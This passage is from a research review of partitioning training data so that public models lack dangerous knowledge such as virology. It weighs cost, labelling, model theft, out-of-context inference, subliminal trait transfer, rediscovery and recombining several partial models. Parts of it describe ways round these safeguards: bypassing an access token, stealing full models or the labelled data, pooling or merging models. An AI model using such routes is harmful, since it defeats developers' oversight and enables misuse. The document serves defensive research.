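Training on a small shard several times makes up for little of the missing data. Lovelace and colleagues found that each extra pass does more damage through overfitting than the last, and that the damage is worse when the model is large for its data. For a 70-billion-weight model on a 70-billion-token shard, their formula implies that the extra training from a second pass would lower the loss by 0.029. Overfitting would raise it by 0.023 in the simplest version of the formula and by 0.068 in the most detailed. These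 figures extrapolate far beyond the models the researchers trained, but they give little reason to expect repetition to replace the missing 95%. Stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70% in their experiments, so it could make a few repetitions worthwhile.

A developer therefore has good reason to shard only the dangerous text and train every model on the rest. But the law treats all text as interchangeable, so its average can't be used to estimate losses in neighbouring subjects.

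### Serving, later training and testing

Systems that combine models token by token run all k models for every token, which takes roughly k times the computing of a single model. Consensus sampling can take even more computing. In the earlier example with three models, an overlap of 0.2 and a limit of 22 rounds, the procedure would generate about nine drafts per request on average if each round had only the guaranteed 10% chance of success. All three models would have to score each draft, and the procedure might still abstain.

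Giving each user one suitable model avoids this, but the developer has to keep every variant available. Five separate models have five times as many weights to store and serve as one, and a rarely used virology model may leave expensive machines idle. Modules add fewer weights. In the GRAM model with 800 million weights, each of the four modules had 49 million, so all four added about a quarter to its size.

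Later training can reduce the compute saved by pretraining one modular model instead of many separate ones. Suppose that teaching a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests takes 10% as much compute as a full pretraining run. Sixteen separate models would then take as much compute as 17.6 pretraining runs. A modular model would take 1.1 runs' worth if all sixteen configurations could share this later training, but 2.6 if each needed its own. Nobody yet knows whether they can share it, since instruction-tuning a GRAM model is still an open problem.

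Each variant also needs its own safety tests, because a combination of modules may behave differently from its parts. Roland and colleagues' main results on dual-use subjects cover the model with no modules, with each module alone and with all four. They omit the other ten of the 16 configurations, those with two or three modules.

### Labelling the data

All four routes need labels, but producing them takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took 1.5 days on 80 H100 chips, and its classifier stage used 0.83% as much compute as training. The developer can reuse the labels for every variant, and labeling compute should shrink relative to training compute for larger models, because a small classifier can scan the text for a model of any size.

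More accurate classifiers cost more to run. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous text a classifier catches with the share of the text it flags that is actually dangerous. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. Defining a subject also takes human work. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 documents, including some that experts had labelled.

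A high score on test documents can hide a large loss of harmless text, because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose that 0.25% of a million documents are dangerous, and that a classifier is right about 94% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 dangerous documents | 2,350 | 150 |
| 997,500 harmless documents | 59,850 | 937,650 |

About 96% of the flagged documents are harmless. A stricter threshold would avoid flagging many of them but miss more of the dangerous ones.

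A second check can reduce the amount of harmless text that filtering discards. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter drops every document that a list of terms flags. They compared it with a version in which a classifier reviews the flagged documents throughout training. With the classifier, the average score on general benchmarks rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, while the average on biothreat questions rose only from 29.9% to 30.5%. Differences this small may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

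Removing dangerous knowledge from training data weakens a model's harmless abilities mostly in closely related subjects. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. Labelling individual tokens removes less harmless material, but when Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens, their models still became slightly worse at biology.

The 150 missed documents matter more with separate runs or a clean base, because they enter the general training data and reach every model. A modular run may direct some of what the model learns from them into the removable weights, as GRAM did when half the labels were missing. Poor labels are therefore an argument for the modular route, even though it gives a weaker structural guarantee.

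### Knowledge that defenders, doctors and programmers need

Partitioning would remove useful knowledge even if every label were correct, because people who prevent harm often need to know how it happens. ShayBenMoshe's list of cybersecurity material to exclude includes every entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, as well as antivirus techniques and fuzzers, which are programs that find bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. Defenders use these to decide what to patch and to find flaws before attackers do.

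One critic objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code. The critic doubted that a warning from the model would help, since users in a hurry would ignore it. Criminals could then take over the vulnerable servers and use them to attack other people. The critic suspected a similar problem in biology, where a model might not know laboratory safety guidelines.

Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest what a doctor using a clean model might experience. They removed all of medicine from the training data, which nobody proposes doing in practice, and the resulting model didn't reliably indicate when it lacked the knowledge to answer. It described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and in another answer fluently explained that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A clean model that lacked only virology could make similar mistakes about viral infections unless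 its developer trained it to refuse such questions or refer users elsewhere.

The usual reply is that vetted users can have the full model, so a hospital or security company need not lose anything. Under Wybitul's proposal, most requests would require no verification, but access to advanced biology, chemical synthesis or cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. The requirements would be public, and anyone refused would learn which credentials they lack.

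This answers much of the objection for large institutions, but Wybitul acknowledges that vetting can reduce privacy, make access unequal and add friction. Volunteers who maintain widely used software and independent security researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. Vetting also can't help people who download open weights, because the developer can't check who uses them. Those users get either a model without the dangerous knowledge or one that anyone can misuse.

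The special-token method of Lee and colleagues avoids the loss by keeping the knowledge in a single model, which also saves the cost of separate training runs. The serving software writes the token at the start of the model's reply, and the model refuses users who paste the token into their own prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the risk if someone bypasses this control, and they recommend the method only as one layer of protection.

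### Securing the full model

Somebody can steal a full model that is kept for vetted users, but a partition can reduce the number of places that hold one. If 1,000 machines serve the public and 10 serve vetted users, only about 1% of the serving machines hold the dangerous knowledge and need the closest guarding. The full model may also be on training machines and in backups, which the partition doesn't protect.

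The four routes expose different things to theft. With a run for every combination, half of the 16 models contain any given subject, and one contains all four. With one run per subject, a thief has to steal four models to get all the subjects. A clean base keeps most of the training free of dangerous knowledge, so the developer could add the subjects on a smaller and better protected set of machines. But if the additions are small adapters, a thief who already has the base needs to steal only those small files.

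The cheapest way to serve a modular model is to keep all the modules on every machine and turn them on only for authorised users, but this is less secure because every machine then holds the full model. Deleting the modules from the public machines fixes this but requires running at least two separate deployments.

Labelling also creates a new security risk, because the developer gathers the dangerous documents in one place. An attacker who stole that collection could use it to restore a clean model's missing knowledge, without the difficulty of assembling the data. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered documents private for safety, even though they had worked only with relatively harmless stand-ins.

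## Experiments on whether a model can infer what was left out

A filter can remove every document that states a dangerous fact and still leave documents that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) mentions descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as a possible source of such hints. Inferring the fact from them is one form of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the text the model is processing. The definition also covers combining two facts that a model learned separately.

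### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each depended on a hidden fact without stating it. They then asked different kinds of questions, which a model could answer reliably only if it had worked out the fact. In one test, the documents gave distances and compass directions between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. For example, one listed its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. None identified City 50337 as Paris. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with memorised figures.

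Fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time across five hidden cities and ten copies. They gave a 57% probability to the right country's food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

| Test | What a training document contained | Amount of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between a hidden city and a known one | 5,045 examples per city | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
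| Coins | Flips of a biased coin | Over 100 flips needed to tell a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 | Answers revealed the right bias in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
| Functions | An input and output of one of 19 hidden functions | 96,000 examples, about 5,000 of them relevant to any one question | GPT-3.5 could write code for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | 6,000 documents | Poor, but better than the baseline |
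| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones was odd | Up to 32,000 relevant examples | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values a probability of 80% |

A model might give the right answer only because it gives that answer often, for example by replying "x + 14" to many questions about functions. The usual baseline was therefore the model's probability of giving the same answer when asked about a different hidden item. With 19 functions, a model that always gave one of the 19 definitions would average 1 in 19 on this baseline. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on all five tests.

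GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tests that used both models. On three of them it was no better at the training task itself, so learning the data more accurately doesn't fully explain its advantage. Treutlein and colleagues caution that the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

Models did worse when the hidden facts were more complex. GPT-3.5 struggled to define functions that combined multiplication and addition, and when it had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything relevant to safety this way. The training data also made the task easier than it would be in pretraining, because thousands of similarly formatted documents all gave evidence of the same few facts.

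GPT-3.5 did worse on every test when it received up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, so the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than by recalling examples when questioned. A clean model could therefore contain an inferred fact before anyone uses it, with no written reasoning for the developer to inspect.

### Linking new data to a familiar concept

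GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to infer that the code name referred to it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that this kind of link explains many of the results. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model, with a LoRA adapter on a single layer, and recorded what the adapter added to the model's internal state at 40 tokens, half of them from unrelated text. The additions nearly always lay along the same line, so the adapter was in effect a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model towards one concept.

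Training such a vector directly, without an adapter, worked about as well. When the training task was to choose the safer of two options, the words most closely aligned with the adapter's vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks, so adding the vector changes the answers to all of them.

If they are right, a model that never learned a subject has less knowledge to be steered towards, which would make a partition more effective. But the evidence covers only a few tasks, and Gemma barely showed the ability on cities and functions when the adapters covered every layer. Treutlein and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 could learn functions such as x + 883, which had probably seldom appeared in its training data, though it already handled addition and numbers well. A dangerous method could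 likewise be an unfamiliar combination of steps that a model has already learned.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed it sample answers in the prompt and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin, which always answers in German. It mostly failed to identify a chatbot that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and one that favours words beginning with vowels. The vowel examples made it less likely to give the correct name.

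Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act in general as if it were from that century. However, this change in manner gives little reason to think that a model could recover a detailed laboratory method in the same way.

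### Combining two separately learned facts

Two harmless documents may together imply something dangerous. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models make such connections without writing out the steps. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in each pair placed in separate documents. For example, one document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To teach the models to combine facts, the training data for 450 of the 693 pairs also included a question that required both, such as where Russ's spouse was born. On the other 243 pairs, all four models scored at chance when they had to answer such questions immediately, even though they had learned both facts.

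Accuracy rose above chance when one of the two facts was real. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Its accuracy averaged about 20% over 17 sets of such facts. It recalled the invented facts correctly over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so combining them perfectly would have given an accuracy of roughly 64%. Accuracy also rose above chance when both facts were invented but appeared in the same training document.

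Balesni and colleagues suspected that training on the first fact teaches the model to answer "Hay", but not to use Hay as the starting point for another lookup. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found support for this. Models begin the second lookup in their middle layers, but after ordinary fine-tuning, the internal state there still resembles the old fact more than the new one. In Qwen2.5, replacing that state with the one the model has when it reads the correct name raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28% to about 55%. A training method designed to produce this state reached 71% on 213 questions, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning and 54% for facts the model already knew. The failure is therefore not a fixed limit of language models, at least when the model already knows the linking person or place.

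Newer models are also better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested whether models could do this without writing out their reasoning, using questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance with four facts. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated the scores.

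Open models show a similar pattern. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models on chains of facts that each model knew individually. Accuracy was 37% to 64% for chains of two facts and at most 12% for four or more. When the prompt supplied the facts, the same models combined two of them every time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models on a trillion tokens. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the direct questions, but only the transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50% on two-step questions about birth years.

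All these limits apply to answers given without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues' models combined the invented facts well when they could write out the steps, and an ordinary assistant can do that whenever a user asks. The difficulty models have in making inferences without writing them out mainly helps developers who read the written reasoning, and does little to keep a model trained on filtered data from connecting facts that the filter left in.

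The results may matter more for adapters. *Position* (2025), a paper on reusing adapters, includes a theorem suggesting that merging two LoRA adapters, each trained on one of two linked facts, does not yield the combined fact.

### What filtered models show directly

Filtered models provide more direct evidence than the experiments with cities, coins and invented marriages, because they lack a dangerous subject or a close stand-in for one. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on biothreat questions asked without answer options. If it had inferred much of the missing biology from chemistry, medicine and general web text, it should have scored higher. But even the unfiltered model was weak, so the result is weak evidence about what a frontier model could infer.

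Maiwald and colleagues got mixed results with protein models. Filtering hurt predictions about retroviruses far more than predictions about the influenza family. The filtered model may have applied what it learned from other proteins to influenza, or the removed sequences may never have taught the unfiltered model much about that family. Filtered models also kept improving on viral proteins as they grew larger, so a model can evidently use the remaining data to learn some of what a filter removes.

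### Text written by another model

A developer may keep every virology paper out of a clean model's training data and still train it on text that a full model wrote. This kind of inheritance is common. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of a model trained on English text from before 1931, points out that modern models are all related through the web, whether they learned from it directly or through synthetic data or distillation (training one model to imitate another).

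The simplest leak occurs when a full model states a withheld fact in a text about something else. A filter can catch this if it is applied as carefully to the synthetic text as to the original data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported a leak that no such filter would catch. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

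Other traits passed the same way. A teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code passed on some of its misalignment through numbers, even though the researchers had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

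A simplified version of the team's proof explains why a common origin matters. Suppose training moved the teacher away from the shared starting weights by a small step Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

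Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from what the teacher learned, and usually moves it slightly closer. The argument does not apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The proof applies to facts as well as preferences. In one of the experiments, a small network trained only to match another network's extra outputs on random noise could then recognise over half of a set of handwritten digits, so a skill can pass between tiny networks with the same starting weights. But none of these experiments transferred a body of facts, such as the answers to questions about virology. A laboratory protocol contains many specific details, whereas a liking for owls contains very little information and can affect many outputs. The inequality also holds when the overlap is tiny. Detailed knowledge therefore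 seems much harder to transmit this way, though the proof doesn't rule it out.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

Even so, partitioning creates conditions in which traits can pass unnoticed from one model to another. If a developer trains a clean base model and adds virology to a copy, the clean and full models share an origin. A modular model uses nearly all the same weights whether its virology module is on or off. Using the full version to write practice conversations for the clean one would let virology papers influence the clean model through text that never mentions a virus. That would break causal exactness, which rules out indirect influence too, even if the clean model gained no useful knowledge.

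The safe rule is to generate synthetic text only with models trained without the withheld subject. A teacher model trained on all the data, but from an unrelated family, would probably avoid passing on knowledge subliminally, but its text could still contain the withheld facts explicitly. The rule should also cover models that grade or select training text, because their choices depend on what they learned.

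Tests on the finished model can't replace records of where its training text came from. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes using questions about 2,344 historical events to check whether models trained on old text know about anything after their cutoff dates. They generally didn't, but this doesn't rule out leaks, because a model may have trained on an account of an event and still fail to recall it when asked.

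### Working out the missing knowledge on demand

A capable model might be able to derive the missing knowledge from general science while it works, without hints or leaks. Some people argue that a system able to reason at length and learn from experience would quickly rebuild any concept its developer had left out. Developers are unlikely to remove those abilities, because the system would be far less useful without them.

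Results from 2026 support part of this view by showing that models can reach important results that nobody had written down. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) cites frontier models' contributions to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and to a construction in which a solution of the equations for fluid flow breaks down in finite time.

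Mathematics is a favourable case for inferring missing knowledge because a model can check its work by calculation. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which have to be observed. They place scientific discoveries between the two, in a frontier of statements that existing data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each statement in the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, the ratio of discoveries to false statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the probability is 10%, a model produces nine plausible falsehoods for every discovery.

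Researchers tested whether models could propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a target pattern of gene regulation. Some answers exactly matched results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more of these discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. A high share of these "monofacts" implies that many facts are missing from the data, so a well-calibrated model assigns more probability to statements it wasn't trained on, both true and false. Monofacts from another science could also help when the researchers combined them with data from the subject itself. A clean model lacks most of the data on the dangerous subject, which may limit what it can rediscover. However, these experiments used harmless subjects and didn't test a filtered model.

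Wrong guesses hinder a model less when they are easy to check. Suppose a laboratory method requires ten independent choices that theory doesn't settle, and a model guesses each one correctly half the time. If only the finished product shows whether the method worked, an attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. If each choice can be tested separately, getting all ten right takes about 20 experiments on average. The argument that a model can't easily rediscover missing knowledge is therefore strongest when experiments are slow and failures don't reveal their cause, and weaker when the model can get quick feedback from a simulation or an automated laboratory.

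Much experimental skill is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and rarely write it down. This limits both clean and full models, since both have read only what people wrote. Defenders of exclusion often cite tacit skill, and it is a reason to doubt that a clean model could replace an expert, but it is just as much a reason to doubt that a full model could. A partition makes the most difference for knowledge that researchers published but nobody could have derived, such as measurements and failed attempts.

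Some apparent rediscoveries may also be memories. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of an open model with 20 billion weights. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of existing theory, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names replaced, against 50% for chance, although it still got the episode on relativity right every time. Five episodes and one modest model are weak evidence about frontier systems, but the drop shows that recall can easily be mistaken for judgement.

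Models trained on old text offer a cleaner test, because their developers can try to exclude everything discovered later. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* started from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It was then rewarded for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and it scored 0.58 on its physics evaluation. But people who knew the later physics chose these observations, so the model didn't have to work out which ones mattered, which is a large part of making a discovery.

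Filtering could be useful even if a model can rederive what it lacks. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post about removable modules raised this possibility as an objection. The reply was that a model given vast amounts of virology in its prompt might derive dangerous instructions, but a developer running a closed model could monitor that text and intervene before the answer appeared. The user would also pay to process millions of tokens that a full model wouldn't need. Someone who has downloaded the weights avoids the monitoring, but if they have the missing documents, retraining the model is probably much cheaper than rediscovering their contents.

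## Whether the missing capability can be rebuilt from several models

Suppose a dangerous task requires four facts, and a developer trains four models that each lack a different one. No model can do the task alone, but any two together have all four facts, because each has the fact the other lacks. A user with access to two models only has to put each question to the one that can answer it. Two models would still be enough if the task required a hundred facts and the developer trained a hundred models that each lacked a different one.

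Cryptographers address this problem with secret sharing, which divides a secret among several holders so that only a large enough group can recover it. To prevent any two of four models from having all the facts a task requires, the developer needs a task with six facts, one for each possible pair of models, and withholds each fact from a different pair.

| Fact | Withheld from models | Held by models |
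|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Each model now holds three facts. Any two models together lack exactly one fact, the one withheld from that pair. Any three together hold all six, because each fact is missing from only two models.

*New General Secret Sharing Scheme Based on Unauthorized Subsets* (Tochikubo, 2016) describes the general rule, which comes from Ito, Saito and Nishizeki. The designer lists the largest groups that must not recover the secret, makes one piece for each group, and gives that piece to everyone outside the group. If there are n models and no t of them may recover the secret together, the number of pieces is the number of ways to choose t models from n. Each model holds a fraction (n − t)/n of the pieces. Preventing any three of four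 models from recovering the secret would therefore leave each model with a quarter of the facts.

The number of pieces grows quickly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

### Why knowledge is hard to share out this way

Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks. To let any two people recover a secret, the designer draws a random line whose height at 0 is the secret and gives each person a different point on it. Suppose the secret is 5 and the line rises by 3 at each step, with numbers starting again at 0 after 10. The first person gets 8 and the second gets 0. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through both that secret at 0 and the first person's point, so the first person learns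 nothing about the secret from that point alone. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret. If recovery must require more than two people, the designer uses a curve of higher degree. No piece takes more storage than the secret.

This works because the designer makes up the pieces at random, so nobody can find a missing piece anywhere else. A developer can't do that with facts about the world. If two models together lack only fact A, a user can get A from a textbook instead of a third model. The user may also guess A if guesses are easy to check, or a model may infer it from the other five facts.

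Partial knowledge is also useful, unlike a single point on Shamir's line. Someone who knows five of the six steps in a procedure knows what to look for next. The developer would also need a complete list of the facts that the task requires, and another for every alternative way of doing it. A classifier would then have to sort documents by individual fact, not just by subject.

### A clean model beside a full one

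A clean public model and a restricted full model don't need such a design. If every public model lacks the same facts, combining them won't supply those facts. Only the full model has them, and anyone who can use it has no need to combine it with others. The developer therefore only has to control access to the full model, whereas a many-way split requires control over which combinations of models each user can access, and ten models already form 45 pairs.

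Giving each vetted user a model that covers one dangerous subject falls between these two designs. It limits what one careless or dishonest user can do, but it does little to stop a group whose members have access to different subjects. For example, a virologist and a security researcher who cooperate can use both of their models to attempt a task that requires both subjects. Pooling adds little for a task within virology alone, because the virologist's model is enough.

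### Joining models that were trained apart

Asking several models in turn is the crudest way to pool them. Researchers have developed closer forms of combination for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper training or the use of data that its owners won't share. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) used three steps:

1. Train one seed model on mixed text.
2. Copy it eight times and train each copy on a different kind of text, such as court opinions or web pages, with no communication between the copies.
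3. To predict the next token, average the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that have predicted the preceding text well.

The weights in step 3 come from Bayes' rule, so no person or classifier has to decide which copy is relevant. If two copies start with equal weight, and the text so far has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under one and 2⁻¹¹⁰ under the other, the first gets about a thousand times as much weight as the second.

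The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for copies with 1.3 billion weights each. All versions used the same total number of training updates.

| Model | Eight kinds of text used in training | Eight other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Copies trained by subject, predictions combined | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Copies trained on random splits, predictions combined | 17.4 | 20.4 |
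| Copies trained by subject, weights averaged equally | 18.0 | 19.5 |

The joined copies did better than the ordinary model even on kinds of text that no copy had specialised in, though they had eight times as many weights in total. Copies trained on random splits did worse, so the gain didn't come only from having more weights. In a larger test with 64 kinds of text, the joined copies matched an ordinary model trained with 2.5 times as much computing.

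Later methods joined the copies more closely. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) turns parts of each copy into the experts of a single mixture-of-experts model, averages the remaining weights, and then trains the whole model further. FlexOlmo trains each expert to work with the same frozen public model, so it does not need that last stage, which would require the data owners to pool their data.

Shi and colleagues raised the public model's average score from 36.9 to 47.8 by adding three experts. A model trained on all the data with twice the compute scored 51.5, so combining the experts achieved about three-quarters of that model's gain. In the full version, with seven added experts, the average across categories rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a relative gain of 24%. This is much less than the 41% they report as their main result.

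The joined model did much better when its experts had been trained for joining. In the smaller test, before an optional stage of router training, it scored 46.7 when the experts had trained alongside the frozen public model and 38.8 when they hadn't. This favours a developer whose models were never meant to be joined, although simply combining the predictions of separately trained experts still scored 43.4.

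Joining also works for models that have already been trained as assistants. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a finished assistant with 7 billion weights and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. After joining the experts, they trained only a small router, using 5% of the instruction data. The joined model scored within one point of each expert in that expert's field. Its overall score was 49.1, compared with 31.3 for the original assistant and 50.5 for a model retrained on everything. Its chat score fell by about ten points.

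### Averaging the weights

Merging the weights of several models into one produces a model that takes less compute to run, but it works only when the models are closely related. According to *NinaXander* (2026), the usual methods assume identical or compatible weights. When Li and colleagues averaged copies that had started from the same random weights but had no shared seed training, perplexity rose into the thousands. Merging also works worse after too much separate training. Morrison and colleagues' experts scored an average of 36.9 after merging if they had gone through only the later stages of training separately, but 6.5 if each had first trained on a large body of text in its own field.

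When the models are closely related, recent merging methods lose little performance. In *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026), five merged experts with 3 billion weights scored 47.6, compared with 48.5 for the separate experts. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) first adapts the experts so that they interfere less with one another. Its best merged models scored on average 3% to 5% higher than the experts in the experts' own fields.

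The benefit of merging depends on how much the models' skills differ. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports a gain of about four percentage points when two models' skills overlapped only partly, and almost none when one model had nearly all the other's skills. Models from a many-way partition have partly overlapping skills, and they usually share a base model, which also makes them good candidates for merging.

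### Skills that no single model had

A joined model that only keeps each expert's skills is no more capable than a user who knows which expert to ask. Joining models is more worrying if it creates a skill that none of them had. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 25,000 pairs, each matching a made-up key to a number. A larger model could do arithmetic but had never seen the keys. They kept both models frozen and trained small connecting layers that let the larger one read the smaller one's internal state.

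| Task | Small model | Large model | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace keys with their numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Do sums with ordinary numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Do sums with keys | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The connecting layers were trained on examples that covered only 20% of the keys, yet the joined model could also do sums with the remaining keys. The paper is inconsistent about whether these examples included the answers to sums or only showed keys being replaced with numbers. The joined model did better on sums with keys than on ordinary sums, which suggests that it was trained on the combined task.

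In a more realistic case, the joined model needed training on text that combined the two models' skills. *BTS* (Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) joined a model specialised in Russian to one specialised in mathematics and tested the result on school mathematics problems in Russian. The joined model solved 16.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for the mathematics model and 9.6% for the Russian model. However, its connecting layers had trained on 2 billion tokens of Russian mathematics, and none of the joined models did well without this text. The original model, trained further on the same text, solved 14.0%, or five fewer of the 250 problems than the joined model.

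Merging weights can produce a combined skill without further training. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging an English mathematics model with models specialised in Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese. On mathematics problems in those languages, the merged models were 10% to 20% more accurate than either original model. But a program has to search for a good way to combine the weights, and it needs examples of the combined task to score each attempt. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) ran 1,000 trials in its search for a Japanese mathematics model.

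Joining models without such examples gives weaker results. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes models trained on different language pairs and joined with no further training. The joined model could translate Spanish, French and Portuguese into English, but it mixed the three languages when translating from English. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) leaves open how to choose and combine adapters for a question whose answer depends on several of them. Its test couldn't settle this because the adapters lacked the information the questions required.

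In the clearest successes, someone already had examples of the combined task. Such examples are easy to produce for school mathematics but much harder to produce for a dangerous task that few people can do. That difficulty gives some protection against joining models internally, but it does little to stop a user from asking the models separately and combining their answers.

None of these methods supplies a fact that all the models lack. The numbers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment came from the small model, which had memorised them. The experiments are therefore evidence against splitting the data among many models that together hold everything, but they give much less reason to doubt the approach of leaving the same subject out of every public model.

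### Access, released weights and other developers

A many-way split keeps the missing capability out of reach only if the developer limits which models each person can use over time. Requiring users to close one account before opening another does little, because they keep the earlier answers. Someone can accumulate small leaks from a near access-free model in a similar way, by querying it repeatedly. People can also share answers or steal accounts, so the developer must assume that some groups will reach more models than any one user is allowed. If the developer offers one clean model and one full model, only access to the full model needs this control.

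If a developer releases the weights of one version with virology and another with cyberattacks, anyone can get both subjects, and no later policy can change that. Released weights also let people join the models internally. Bansal and colleagues' method for doing this requires access to both models' internal states and the ability to pass gradients through them, which an ordinary chat service doesn't offer. Versions built from the same base are the easiest to merge, and Roland and colleagues' modules worked together without having been trained together. A developer who wants to release weights should therefore withhold the same subjects from every released version, including later ones.

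A company can't control other developers' models. If a competitor sells anyone an equally capable model that includes the dangerous knowledge, a user willing to switch can easily get around the partition. The partition then doesn't make the knowledge scarce, though it still keeps the first company's model from contributing and may help if the model itself is the adversary.

A partition achieves more if competitors also vet access to their full models, or if the unrestricted full models are weaker. If the best unrestricted full model is a year behind the best clean model, the partition delays the sale of the most advanced help with the dangerous subject by up to a year. The delay may be shorter because a user can give the clean model information from the weaker one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could misuse combinations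 of individually safe models where single models were not enough, and warned that any new release could create new risks.

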